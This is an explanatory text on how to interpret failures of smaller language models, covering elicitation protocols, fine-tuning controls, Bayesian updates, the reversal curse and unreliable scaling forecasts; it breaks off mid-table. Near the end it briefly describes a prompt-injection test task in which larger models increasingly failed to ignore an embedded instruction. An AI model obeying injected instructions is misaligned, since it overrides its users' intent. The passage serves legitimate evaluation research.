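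More reasoning tokens let the model work in steps. Success shows that it can do the task with that much room to reason, but not that it can answer immediately. A failure is less conclusive, because writing out steps sometimes helps only larger models. The experimenter should also count how many answers hit the token limit, because they are scored as wrong even if the reasoning was sound.

In probing, a researcher records the model's internal activity and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the answer from it. *XCOMPS* (2025) ranks probing as closest to measuring competence, followed by probabilities and then prompts. But a successful probe shows only that the answer can be recovered from this activity. The model may never use that information, and a powerful probe may have worked out the answer itself. Researchers therefore prefer simple linear probes, and they can disable the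 relevant part of the network to see whether performance drops.

The last step is light fine-tuning, a short round of further training on examples of the task. Success shows that a model of this size can do the task after that training, but it is much harder to tell whether the model had the ability before.

### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

If a small model fails, trains on solved examples and then passes, it may have learned the task from those examples. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add starting from random weights, so success after enough training is not evidence of what a model learned in pretraining.

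Even light fine-tuning may teach a model part of a task, although the usual reply is that it supplies too little information to teach the task. There are 810,000 possible additions of two three-digit numbers, and 100 examples cover about 0.01% of them. If a model trained on those examples solves most of the other additions, it has not memorised the answers to those, but it could have learned something general. For instance, if pretraining taught it single-digit sums and the examples taught it to carry, then fine-tuning revealed one part of the ability and taught another.

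How much it matters whether a model learned the task during fine-tuning depends on the claim. If the claim is that models of this size cannot do the task, a success refutes it even if the model learned the task entirely from fine-tuning. If the claim is that pretraining at this size produces the ability, the experimenter must show that the ability did not come from fine-tuning. Researchers who fine-tune small models to forecast the abilities of larger ones need to check whether the forecast comes true. For a claim about pretraining, four controls help to separate what the model learned in pretraining from what it learned in fine-tuning.

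One way to check whether training examples taught a small model the task or just the answer format is to use few examples and vary their number, say 10, 30, 100 and 300. A score that jumps after 10 and then stays level suggests that the model mostly needed to learn the format, while a steady rise suggests that it is learning the task. Training only on easier problems in the same format is a stricter test. If a model trained on single-digit sums without carrying can add three-digit numbers that require it, the examples cannot have taught it to carry.

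Another check is to test the model on a form of the task that was held out of training. A model trained on problems like "247 + 385 =" should also solve sums written in words or set in a story. If it cannot, it may have learned only a narrow pattern, although the new form may also require other skills.

A control task shows how much the same fine-tuning can teach from scratch. It has the same form as the real task but uses an arbitrary rule, so pretraining cannot have covered it. Hewitt and Liang proposed such tasks for probes, and *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (Griffiths and Musolesi, 2026) cites them for the argument that a probe's capacity should be limited. For addition, the experimenter could fill a ten-by-ten table with random digits and have the model use it to combine two numbers digit by digit. A hundred examples would show more than nine-tenths of the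 table's entries. If the model learns this rule as well as it learns addition, its success at addition is weak evidence of an earlier ability. But a random table has no pattern to discover, so a model that fails to learn it may still have learned addition from the fine-tuning examples.

The last control is a model with the same design and fine-tuning, but randomly initialised instead of pretrained. If it does as well as the pretrained model, pretraining made no measurable difference. If it does much worse, pretraining helped, though perhaps only by helping the model learn faster during fine-tuning.

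### What pretraining gave and what fine-tuning added

Griffiths and Musolesi used this last control to study whether models can tell who did what to whom in a sentence. They trained models of four sizes on Wikipedia text, then gave each model a sentence and a question such as "Who took a walk?" The model had to mark the answer in the sentence. The score, F1, measures the overlap between the marked words and the right ones.

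In one condition, they trained every parameter on the task. In another, they froze the pretrained transformer blocks, the layers that do most of the processing, and trained only a simple output layer and the token embeddings, the numbers that represent each token at the input. The control matched the frozen condition, except that the blocks had random values. The stricter test in the last row allowed almost no training of the embeddings.

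| Parameters in the blocks | 0.4 million | 3.2 million | 18.9 million | 56.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random blocks, frozen | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Pretrained blocks, frozen | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Everything trained | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |
| Gain from pretraining in the stricter test | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.6 |

Pretrained blocks scored 12 to 19 points higher than the random control, and full fine-tuning added another 8 to 21 points. Pretraining accounted for 60% of the total gain at the smallest size and 47% at the two largest. Larger models gained more from both, but the gain from full fine-tuning grew faster, so pretraining's share fell.

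Part of these gains comes from training the embeddings, which can adapt the input to the pretrained blocks. The researchers had left the embeddings trainable because the models had never seen the symbol that separates question from sentence. In a stricter test, they froze all embeddings except that symbol's. The gain at the largest model size fell from 18.6 points to 3.6, and at the two smallest sizes it was indistinguishable from zero.

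Griffiths and Musolesi think that one trainable symbol is too narrow a channel for the smallest models. They also cite scores of 10% to 26% from probes on the untouched pretrained layers, and conclude that the ability emerges from pretraining even at small scales. The stricter test supports this conclusion for the two larger sizes but doesn't settle it for the smaller ones. The study would also have benefited from training every parameter of a randomly initialised model on the task, to show how much full fine-tuning can teach without pretraining.

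### Equal effort and easier items

A comparison of model sizes can still be unfair when reasoning effort is equal, if one size gets more help at other steps. Trying ten prompts on the large model and one on the small model will exaggerate the benefit of size, while trying new prompts only on the small model until one works will understate it. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar imbalance in comparisons between models and people, who often get instructions and practice trials while models get neither.

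Equal effort means taking every model size through the same steps, with the same number of attempts at each step. The final prompt can differ, because the best of five wordings may not be the same at every size. In fine-tuning, every size should get the same examples and the same number of learning rates to try, because the best learning rate may also differ. The number of seeds should be the same for every size too.

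Every test also needs a positive control, an easier item that the small model should pass if the test works. It keeps the instructions, answer format and length but simplifies the part that requires the ability. For three-digit addition, 2 + 3 in the same format would work. If the model fails that, its failure on 247 + 385 isn't evidence that it can't carry. In Hu and Frank's grammar test, the Pythia and OLMo models scored close to chance at every size when they had to reply with the number of the better sentence. A few pairs with an obviously garbled sentence would have shown whether the models could use that reply format.

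A success needs the opposite check, to see whether the model could have found the answer from other clues. Pasternak removed the context that determined the right answer, so a model with no other clues should have scored 50%. Larger models scored slightly above 50%, which revealed a small bias in the sentences, but they scored much higher with the context.

### A protocol for three-digit addition at three sizes

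Suppose a group has pretrained models with 0.5, 2 and 8 billion parameters, built alike, and wants to know which of them can add three-digit numbers. Before testing, it sets the pass mark at 50% of sums exactly right and writes 200 problems for choosing prompts and another 400 for the reported scores. It also decides to give each model five prompt wordings, eight worked examples, 20 attempts per problem, 500 reasoning tokens, one linear probe, and fine-tuning on 100 sums with three seeds. The results below are invented.

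| Test | 0.5 billion | 2 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, single-digit sums (positive control) | 12% | 71% | 98% |
| Plain prompt | 0% | 4% | 78% |
| Worked examples, single-digit sums (positive control) | 91% | 97% | 99% |
| Worked examples | 0% | 58% | 91% |
| Right answer most probable of five (guessing: 20%) | 22% | 83% | 97% |
| At least one right answer in 20 attempts | 1% | 86% | 99% |
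| Up to 500 reasoning tokens | 0% | 66% | 95% |
| Probe for the last digit of the sum (guessing: 10%) | 31% | 88% | 99% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 sums | 54% | 93% | 99% |

All three models complete a step before the group starts the next one. The group stops when every model has reached the pass mark by writing the right answer in a single attempt, or when the list is finished. It adds no steps after seeing the results. The scores for probabilities, repeated attempts and the probe count as signs of partial ability. If a model fails a step and scores below 80% on the single-digit sums, the group records that step as an invalid test for that model, not as evidence that it cannot add.

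Under this rule, the smallest model's score of zero counts as a failure only on the prompt with worked examples, because the model solved 91% of the easy sums in that format. The limit from the previous section puts its true accuracy with that prompt below about 0.75%. The model solved 1% of the sums when given 20 attempts at each, but this isn't evidence of ability, since 20 random guesses among the 1,799 possible answers would succeed about as often. The probe detected some information about the last digit, and the group should compare this result with that of the same probe on a randomly initialised model.

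The smallest model passes only after fine-tuning, so the group runs the controls. Suppose a randomly initialised model gets 0% after the same training, while the pretrained model gets 3% on the random digit table and 41% on sums written in words. Pretraining then gave the smallest model much of what it needed, but the group cannot say that the model could add before fine-tuning. Its report should list the score at each step, because the model size at which the ability appears depends on how much effort goes into eliciting it. That size is between 2 and 8 billion parameters with a plain prompt, and between 0.5 and 2 billion with eight worked examples.

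## What a failure on smaller models shows

A small model can fail even a fair test, with enough questions and plenty of help. What that failure shows about the target model depends on how likely small models were to fail anyway.

### Why a success is usually better evidence than a failure

*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) argues that positive results on well-designed tests are much more reliable than negative ones. A model that has an ability, especially a small model, can still fail a test of it because of the instructions or the answer format. A right answer has fewer possible explanations, and a careful experimenter can rule out most of the misleading ones, such as luck, a memorised solution or a clue in the question.

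Bowman's clearest example is step-by-step reasoning. Adding "think step by step" to a prompt can lead a model to solve whole categories of problems that it otherwise fails. OpenAI had deployed GPT-3 widely for several months before anyone discovered that it could reason this way. Until then, its failures on those problems looked like limits of the model.

Bowman also warns against relying on a single success, especially one picked for a demonstration, since the model may have memorised that example without being able to do the task in general. The asymmetry between success and failure therefore holds only for good tests.

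A published success is also likely to stay true of new models for longer than a published failure. This is because developers try to preserve a model's successes in the next generation and remove its failures, as Bowman (2021) points out in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*.

### How much a null result should change an estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let p be the probability, before the experiment, that the target model has the ability. Let q be the probability that the small models would fail even if the target has it. If the small models are certain to fail when the target lacks the ability, then after a failure the probability that the target has it is

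pq / (pq + 1 − p)

Suppose the probability p that the target model has the ability is 50% before the experiment, and that small models would always fail if the target lacked it. If small models would also fail 80% of the time when the target has the ability, their failure lowers the estimate to 0.4 / 0.9, or 44%. If they would fail only 10% of the time, it lowers the estimate to 0.05 / 0.55, or 9%. The experimenter sees the same scores in both cases, so can't tell from the scores alone how far to lower the estimate.

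Let s be the probability that the small models have the ability if the target does, and let d be the probability that the test detects the ability in small models that have it. Then q = 1 − sd.

| Small models share the ability (s) | Test detects it (d) | Small models fail anyway (q) | Estimate for the target after a null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 80% | 44% |
| 25% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| 90% | 50% | 55% | 35% |
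| 90% | 100% | 10% | 9% |

A better test changes the estimate a lot when small models probably share the ability. If they probably lack it, even a perfect test barely changes the estimate, and the money is better spent on a model closer to the target.

Many failures can provide little more evidence than one. If ten small models each had an independent 80% chance of failing, ten failures would multiply the odds by 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, and lower the estimate from 50% to 10%. But if all ten are below the size at which the ability appears, they fail together, and the estimate falls only to 44%, the same as after one failure. Testing ten models of similar size is therefore a poor substitute for testing one much larger model.

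By the same arithmetic, a success can be more informative than a failure. Suppose the small models pass 20% of the time if the target has the ability and 5% of the time, by accident, if it does not. A success then raises the estimate from 50% to 80%, while a failure lowers it only to 46%. On a poor test, a failure can be more informative. If clues in the questions let half of the models without the ability pass, along with 90% of those that have it, a success raises the estimate from 50% to 64% and a failure lowers it to 17%.

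Nobody knows q exactly, but past results give a rough idea. Smaller models scored near chance on 112 of the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues sorted, and larger models beat chance on 67 of those (60%), so predicting that the larger models would fail too would have been wrong more often than right. This is a reason for caution, but the percentage depends on which models the researchers compared, so it should not be used in the formula for another experiment.

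The starting estimate is also a judgement, and people have sometimes set it too low. Bowman describes a competition in summer 2021 in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores on two tests for each of the next four years. The best scores a year later were well above the forecast for 2024.

### Failures that later models overturned

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman collected cases in which researchers described the best systems as less capable than they were. The cases date from before ChatGPT and the models are now obsolete, but the mistakes are easy to repeat.

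One case involves SQuAD, a test in which a system answers questions about a passage. In 2017, Jia and Liang altered the test automatically in ways that fooled the best systems of the time but not people. Later papers cited the result as evidence of a weakness in deep learning in general. By then, developers had begun to pretrain models on large amounts of text, and these models did much better. The scores below measure overlap with the right answer.

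| System | Year | Original test | First altered test | Second altered test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (several models combined) | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

XLNet still had the weakness, losing 20 points on the first altered test compared with ReasoNet's 42. But it was no longer true that current systems failed as badly as those of 2017. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale, because the training method had also changed.

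Winograd schemas, which test common sense through pronouns, are another case. In "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because it was too big", the system has to work out whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. BERT did slightly worse than chance on one set of these schemas, while DeBERTa, a later model with a very similar design, got 96% right. Analysts could have run most of their BERT experiments on DeBERTa without changing the method.

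Papers that analyzed language models often studied old ones. Bowman took a random sample of ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None of them studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. The median delay between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years, and at a second conference that year it was two years. Someone reading the literature would therefore have compared the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. Some delay is unavoidable, because careful analysis takes time and using older models makes it easier to check earlier findings.

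Bowman also criticises how researchers read scores on adversarial tests, which include only questions that a chosen model gets wrong. That model scores zero by construction, and similar models will do badly whatever their ability. Even a careful person could score zero on a test made up only of questions where they disagreed with the majority. Such a test can help researchers find weaknesses, but the score does not measure how common they are.

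From these cases he derived a rule for anyone who describes a model's failure. The description should make clear

- what kind of model failed,
- whether it is significantly less capable than the best current models,
- whether someone designed the test to trick that model or one like it.

A limitation can be real even when an argument for it is bad. In 2021, Bowman criticised the claim that language models ignore negation, on the grounds that the evidence came from an adversarial test. Two years later, in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, he listed negation among the areas where models did seem to have systematic weaknesses, based on sounder experiments.

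### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

Failures now go out of date much faster. ARC-AGI-3 tests systems on unfamiliar games without instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal by playing (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

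Astra also scored 99.9%, but this is not comparable with the earlier scores because it comes from a different harness, the software that connects the model to the test. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Many reports compare the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this comparison, which TNW's own coverage had also made, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair one.

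A critic in March could have said correctly that the best models failed at these games. Extending that claim to models trained in the same way would have been a guess, and extending it to any language model would have been wrong within six months. But the rise is poor evidence that scale alone removes failures. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, so training methods changed, whether or not size did. One model's scores also differed by 37 points between the two harnesses, so the set-up can cause part of a failure on this test.

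### A null result from a rare outcome

Studies of the most capable models can also produce weak null results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models of the time. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks modelled on producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed three core tasks.

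Four of 77 people with access to the models finished (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times the rate without them. Only nine people finished in total, so two more in the group with models would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

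The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Someone who had thought it equally likely that models double the odds or make no difference should respond to this null result by lowering the probability of a doubling only from 50% to 39%. With the same starting point, the probability of a tripling falls to 21%. The trial is therefore moderate evidence against a very large effect and weak evidence against a smaller one.

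More detailed measures suggested some benefit. Participants with models were ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps. In growing cells, the one core task that many people completed, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (p = 0.059). A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. They reported that the models did not substantially increase completion, which accurately describes the trial's results, but the interval is too wide to rule out a substantial benefit.

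The result also reflects the models available at the time. Most were from mid-2025, and participants had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Participants may also not have drawn out the models' full abilities. Four in ten of those given models never uploaded an image for analysis, though heavier use did not predict success. Hong and colleagues therefore advise against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case for frontier models.

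### The reversal curse, a failure that recurred across sizes

Some failures persist as models grow. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" does not learn that B is A. They invented celebrities, such as a film director named Daphne Barrington, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about them. The name always came before the description in one set of facts and after it in the other.

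When a question followed the same order as the training sentences, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50% of the time. When the question reversed that order, it scored 0.1% on names and 0% on descriptions. This is a much stronger null result than a score of zero alone, because the researchers had dealt with most of the other explanations.

The questions in the original order served as a positive control, showing that the model had learned the facts and could answer in the required form. The models ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, with three fine-tuning runs at each of four sizes. The probability of the right name, which could have revealed partial knowledge, was not reliably higher than that of a random name, and in 11 of the 12 runs it was slightly lower on average. Different training settings, more data, paraphrases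 of each fact, and examples of other facts in both orders did not help. Models from another family, Llama, failed in the same way.

The failure occurs when a model learns "A is B" from training. If "A is B" appears in the prompt instead, models can infer that B is A. Berglund and colleagues also acknowledge that a negative is hard to prove, since there could always be some setting in which a model avoids the problem.

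The training objective offers a good explanation for why size didn't help. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training a model to predict the next token of "A is B" rewards it for predicting B after A, but never for predicting A after B. Adding parameters doesn't change that, and more text helps only if it contains the fact in both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that the problem remains even with trillions of training tokens, because word frequencies are very uneven. Most names are rare, so a rare fact may appear in only one order.

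This also complicates tests on real facts. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it could name a parent 79% of the time. When they gave it those parents' names and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time. The gap is consistent with the reversal curse, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training text. A newer model with a higher score might have overcome the problem, or it might have seen more of the facts in both orders.

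### What happened to the reversal curse later

The original finding still held in 2026 for ordinary training. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 by next-token prediction and again got reversal scores near zero. They then tried masked training, in which some of the words are hidden and the model has to fill them in, so it sometimes has to predict the name from the description. BERT-Large, a masked model with 340 million parameters, got 86.4% of the reversed celebrity questions right. Gemma reached 45.0% when it was trained on a copy of each sentence with words hidden, followed by the full sentence.

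BERT-Large has less than a tenth of Gemma's parameters, so the larger model's failure can't be due to having too few parameters. The researchers also tested the explanation directly by repeating the masked training without ever hiding the first item of the fact, which is the one the reversed question asks for. Reversal accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run this check.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) present a more serious challenge in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*. They added training sentences that link each name to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", while keeping next-token prediction and leaving out any reversed facts. A 1-billion-parameter model then got about 50% of reversed questions right, compared with almost none without these sentences.

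They also prove that this can work in a very simple one-layer network. After training on forward facts alone, the network gives every candidate the same score on a reversed question, but with the added sentences it scores the right candidate highest. The proof assumes that the network represents a relation and its reverse, such as "husband" and "wife", as exact opposites, and that its attention is fixed. It explains how the method could work but does not guarantee the same result in a large model.

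These results narrow the 2023 finding without overturning it. Researchers can no longer safely claim that left-to-right language models cannot learn reversed facts without training on the reversed order. Good evidence still shows that ordinary training on facts in one order does not teach the other order, and that adding parameters does not help over a wide range of sizes. None of these later experiments used a model near the 2026 frontier.

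Coda-Forno and colleagues also question whether the successful models learned a general rule. They found that a model's internal activity for a fact was far from its activity for the reversed fact. In Gemma, a simple classifier could not distinguish the change in activity between a fact and its reverse from the change between two unrelated facts. The models may therefore have stored each fact and its reverse separately. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so a more complex link between the two remains possible.

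### When "a larger model might do it" becomes unfalsifiable

When small models produce a null result, a critic can reply that a larger model might succeed. That reply would have been right after GPT-3 failed the Word in Context test, since a larger model later succeeded. But if critics give the same reply after every failure, whatever the model's size, no result can count against their claim.

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate two claims about scale. The weak version is that loss keeps following a scaling law, which is falsifiable because the loss could stop falling. The strong version is that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. They argue that the strong version cannot be falsified because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when.

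No number of failures can disprove the claim that some larger model will succeed, because there is always a larger one to try. The claim becomes testable when it sets limits, such as a maximum model size.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's criticism applies to forecasts, not to past observations. Anyone could check that GPT-3 became able to add three-digit numbers between 13 and 175 billion parameters. Further abilities may still emerge, but their argument shows that a bare prediction of emergence cannot fail a test, so it gains no support from passing one.

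They ask researchers to predict exact abilities before scaling up, use a range of metrics and register their predictions in advance. A critic who wants to discount a null result from smaller models should therefore specify the ability, the test, the passing score, the help the model may have, and the scale or pretraining loss by which a model will pass. For the reversal curse, a critic might predict that a model with a trillion parameters, fine-tuned by next-token prediction on names followed by descriptions, will give the right name for at least 10% of the descriptions. If such a model scores zero, the prediction was wrong, even if the critic still hopes that a model with ten trillion parameters will succeed.

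The critic also needs evidence that q is high, meaning that small models would probably fail even if the target could do the task. For example, the small models' scores may have been at the floor, similar abilities may have appeared only in larger models, or a continuous metric may show an improvement that exact match hides. Without such evidence, the reply gives the experimenter no reason to be more uncertain than they should already have been.

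Researchers who report a limit should also explain why they expect a larger model to fail. An argument from principle can help, but only for the claim it covers. Bowman discusses a 2020 argument by Bender and Koller that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. He accepts the argument if meaning is a relation between language and the outside world. But the argument does not predict how well a system will do on tasks that take place entirely in text, so it does not support researchers who cite it as evidence of poor performance on them.

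### Diagnosing and reporting a null

The table lists five explanations for a null result and a way to test each. More than one may apply, and the first two usually take the least computation to test.

| Explanation | Typical sign | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | The exact-match score is zero or at chance, but a continuous metric beats its baseline | Add questions or easier items, and report the continuous score for every size |
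| Weak elicitation | The model fails easy items in the same format, or its score changes greatly with the prompt | Fix the format, then repeat the same elicitation steps at every size |
| Unlucky seed | Runs of the same size disagree, or a smaller model of the same kind succeeds | Train more seeds at that size, or test other models of about that size |
| Narrow range | Every tested model stays at the baseline on all metrics, and all are much smaller than the target | Test a model near the target's size, or train a small one for much longer |
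| Real limit | Models pass the positive control but stay at the baseline across a wide range of sizes and several seeds | Change the suspected cause while keeping size fixed, and test the most capable model available |

Researchers diagnose a real limit by ruling out other explanations, so the diagnosis is always provisional. It becomes much stronger when they can switch the failure on and off, as Coda-Forno and colleagues did by choosing which words to hide. Researchers also need to state what the limit applies to. The reversal curse, for example, is a limit of a particular way of training, so calling it a limit of language models would be too broad.

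The wording of a report should follow from the diagnosis. Suppose a group has tested three sizes from one family on 400 problems, and all three scored zero. Using Bowman's rule and the upper limit for a score of zero, the group could write:

In March 2026, three models from one family, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and one training run each, solved none of 400 problems when given a prompt with eight worked examples. With this prompt, each model's accuracy is probably below 0.75%. All three models solved more than 90% of easier problems in the same format. The models are much less capable than the best current ones. Failure by these or similar models was not a reason we chose the 400 problems. We do not know whether larger models can solve those problems.

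If the evidence supports a broader claim, the report should make a prediction that could turn out wrong. For the 2023 reversal experiment, this might read:

GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, fine-tuned on facts stated in one order, almost never recalled them in reverse. In three runs per size, the models gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. We expect the same of larger models trained this way. We would be wrong if such a model reached a reversal accuracy above 10% on facts it had seen in only one order.

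## Predicting larger models from smaller ones

Researchers usually predict whether a larger model will pass a test by testing several smaller models, fitting a curve to the results and extending it to the larger model's size. This method is often unreliable for task scores, unlike for pretraining loss, and it fails when the small models score near zero.

### Why scores near zero give a curve nothing to extend

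Accuracy can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so researchers often fit an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid. If C is the base-10 logarithm of training computation, then

accuracy = σ(b(C − m)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Accuracy reaches 50% at C = m, and b sets how steeply it rises. The table shows how many of 1,000 questions a model would get right on average under two such curves. Curve A has b = 2 and m = 24, and curve B has b = 4 and m = 22.5.

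| Training computation (FLOP) | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| 10²⁰ | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 10²¹ | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10²³ | 119 | 881 |

The three smaller models will probably get zero, zero and two or three questions right under either curve. These results fit both curves, but curve A predicts 12% for the largest model and curve B predicts 88%. Fitting software will still return a single curve, and which one depends on small chance variations in the data. Adding questions helps only slowly, since even with 30,000 the 10²⁰ model would get about ten right under curve A and one under curve B.

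Real forecasts go wrong in the same way. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to the results of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition. The curve predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score almost 100%, but the model scored 12%.

They also used Delphi, a series of open-weight models trained with twelve levels of computation, from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. On GSM8K, every Delphi model below 10²² FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2%, and the largest scored 25.9%. A sigmoid fitted to the three smallest levels predicted too high a score for the largest model, but one fitted to all models up to 10²⁰ FLOP predicted a score 13 points too low. Adding models up to 10²² FLOP reduced that error only to 12 points.

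### How often task scores follow a usable trend

Scores above the floor don't guarantee a usable trend either. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models of different sizes on several collections of web text. The tasks included well-known tests such as HellaSwag and parts of BIG-Bench. For each one, they checked whether the score y closely followed

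y = a·e^(cx) + b

where x is a measure of the model's loss on held-out text, and a, b and c are fitted numbers. Plotted against e^(cx), such a task gives a straight line, which is easy to extend.

Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) fitted well. On the other 28, scores fell with scale, changed direction, varied too much to show a clear line, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose along an S-shaped curve. The researchers sorted the tasks without a numerical cut-off for a good fit, so the 39% depends partly on their judgement.

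Whether a task shows a regular trend can also depend on how the experiment is set up. Ten of the tasks also appeared in a second study, by Magnusson and colleagues. Scores on CommonsenseQA went up and down with scale in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second, where the questions had a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in the first study but not in the second, because the second study's models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho left a third task out of their analysis because the first study's testing software had marked wrong answers as correct.

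The 39% figure therefore describes one collection of tasks, models and test settings, not the chance that any new forecast will succeed. But it is low enough that experimenters should show that a trend holds for their task before extrapolating from it, using the same prompts, answer options and scoring that they will use to test the target model.

### Trends that reverse

Some tasks show a clear trend in which larger models do worse, called inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest to find such tasks. They tested the entries on models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, including private models from Anthropic and DeepMind that participants could not use when designing their questions. Eleven of the 99 entries won a prize. On every winning task, crowd workers agreed with at least 98% of the sampled answers. This check was necessary because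 a test with a wrong answer key would also show inverse scaling.

The organisers suggest four causes. Larger models may rely more on text they have memorised. For example, they more often correct the misspelling "prios" to "priors" when asked to repeat a sentence containing it. They may also imitate faulty patterns in their training text. In other tasks, an easier problem distracts from the real one, as when someone inserts "not" into a familiar question and the model answers the original version. Finally, the solved examples in a prompt can be correct but misleading. In one task, every example describes a bet whose outcome matched its expected value, but the final question describes a good bet that lost or a bad one that won.

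*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) then tested the same eleven tasks on PaLM models with 1 to 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about 4.5 times as much computation as the largest model in the contest. Scores still fell steadily with scale on only four tasks. They fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. Extending the contest's downward curves would therefore have predicted the wrong direction of change for the last increase in model size on seven of the eleven tasks.

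The researchers suggest that the distracting problem causes the U-shape. To see how, suppose a question has two options. A model solves the real problem with probability t, falls for the distraction with probability d, and otherwise guesses, so its accuracy is t + (1 − t − d)/2.

| Model | Solves the real problem | Falls for the distraction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 0% | 50% |
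| Medium | 10% | 60% | 25% |
| Large | 80% | 10% | 85% |

A straight line through the first two models' scores falls to 0%. But the medium model's score is a warning, because a score reliably below chance means that the model is responding to something in the question. The experimenter should find out which wrong answer it gives most often and why. Wei, Kim and colleagues did not test their explanation directly. On many of the U-shaped tasks, the largest model still did no better than the smallest.

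The prompt can also change whether performance improves or declines with scale. When the prompt included one solved example, the scaling curves for the four tasks where performance had still declined with scale became U-shaped or flat.

Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. In the contest's Prompt Injection task, the prompt tells the model to ignore any later instructions and then includes one. As models got larger, they at first got better at ignoring it and then got worse. A safety team that had tested only the smaller models would have expected further improvement.

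Because contestants searched for these tasks, the prizes don't show how common inverse scaling is, but it also occurs in ordinary tests. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* found some cases among its 46 tasks, and *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) found others in models that process both images and text. Inverse scaling appeared in at least three of four model families on 13 subtasks, including organic chemistry and reasoning about several views of a scene, and in exactly two families on another 29. Chance is a less likely explanation when the pattern recurs in several families than when it appears in a single pair of models.

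### Using loss as the predictor

One remedy is to divide the forecast into steps. Researchers first predict the larger model's loss on general text, and then predict its performance on the task from that loss. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied the second step with over 6,000 snapshots of models. Their measure of task performance was the loss on the right answer, given the question. It followed

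task loss = K(general loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

where E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that models trained on that text could reach, and K and κ are fitted numbers.

The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time and checked whether the new models stayed on the same curve. Model size, context length and the optimisation settings they tried made almost no difference. Replacing Llama's design with Mamba, which processes text very differently, also made little difference, but changing the training text moved the whole curve.

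The table compares four of their models, each with about 420 million parameters and 8 billion training tokens. C4 and the Pile are two large text collections, and the general loss is measured on a third, FineWeb-Edu.

| Design | Training text | General loss | HellaSwag loss | MMLU loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
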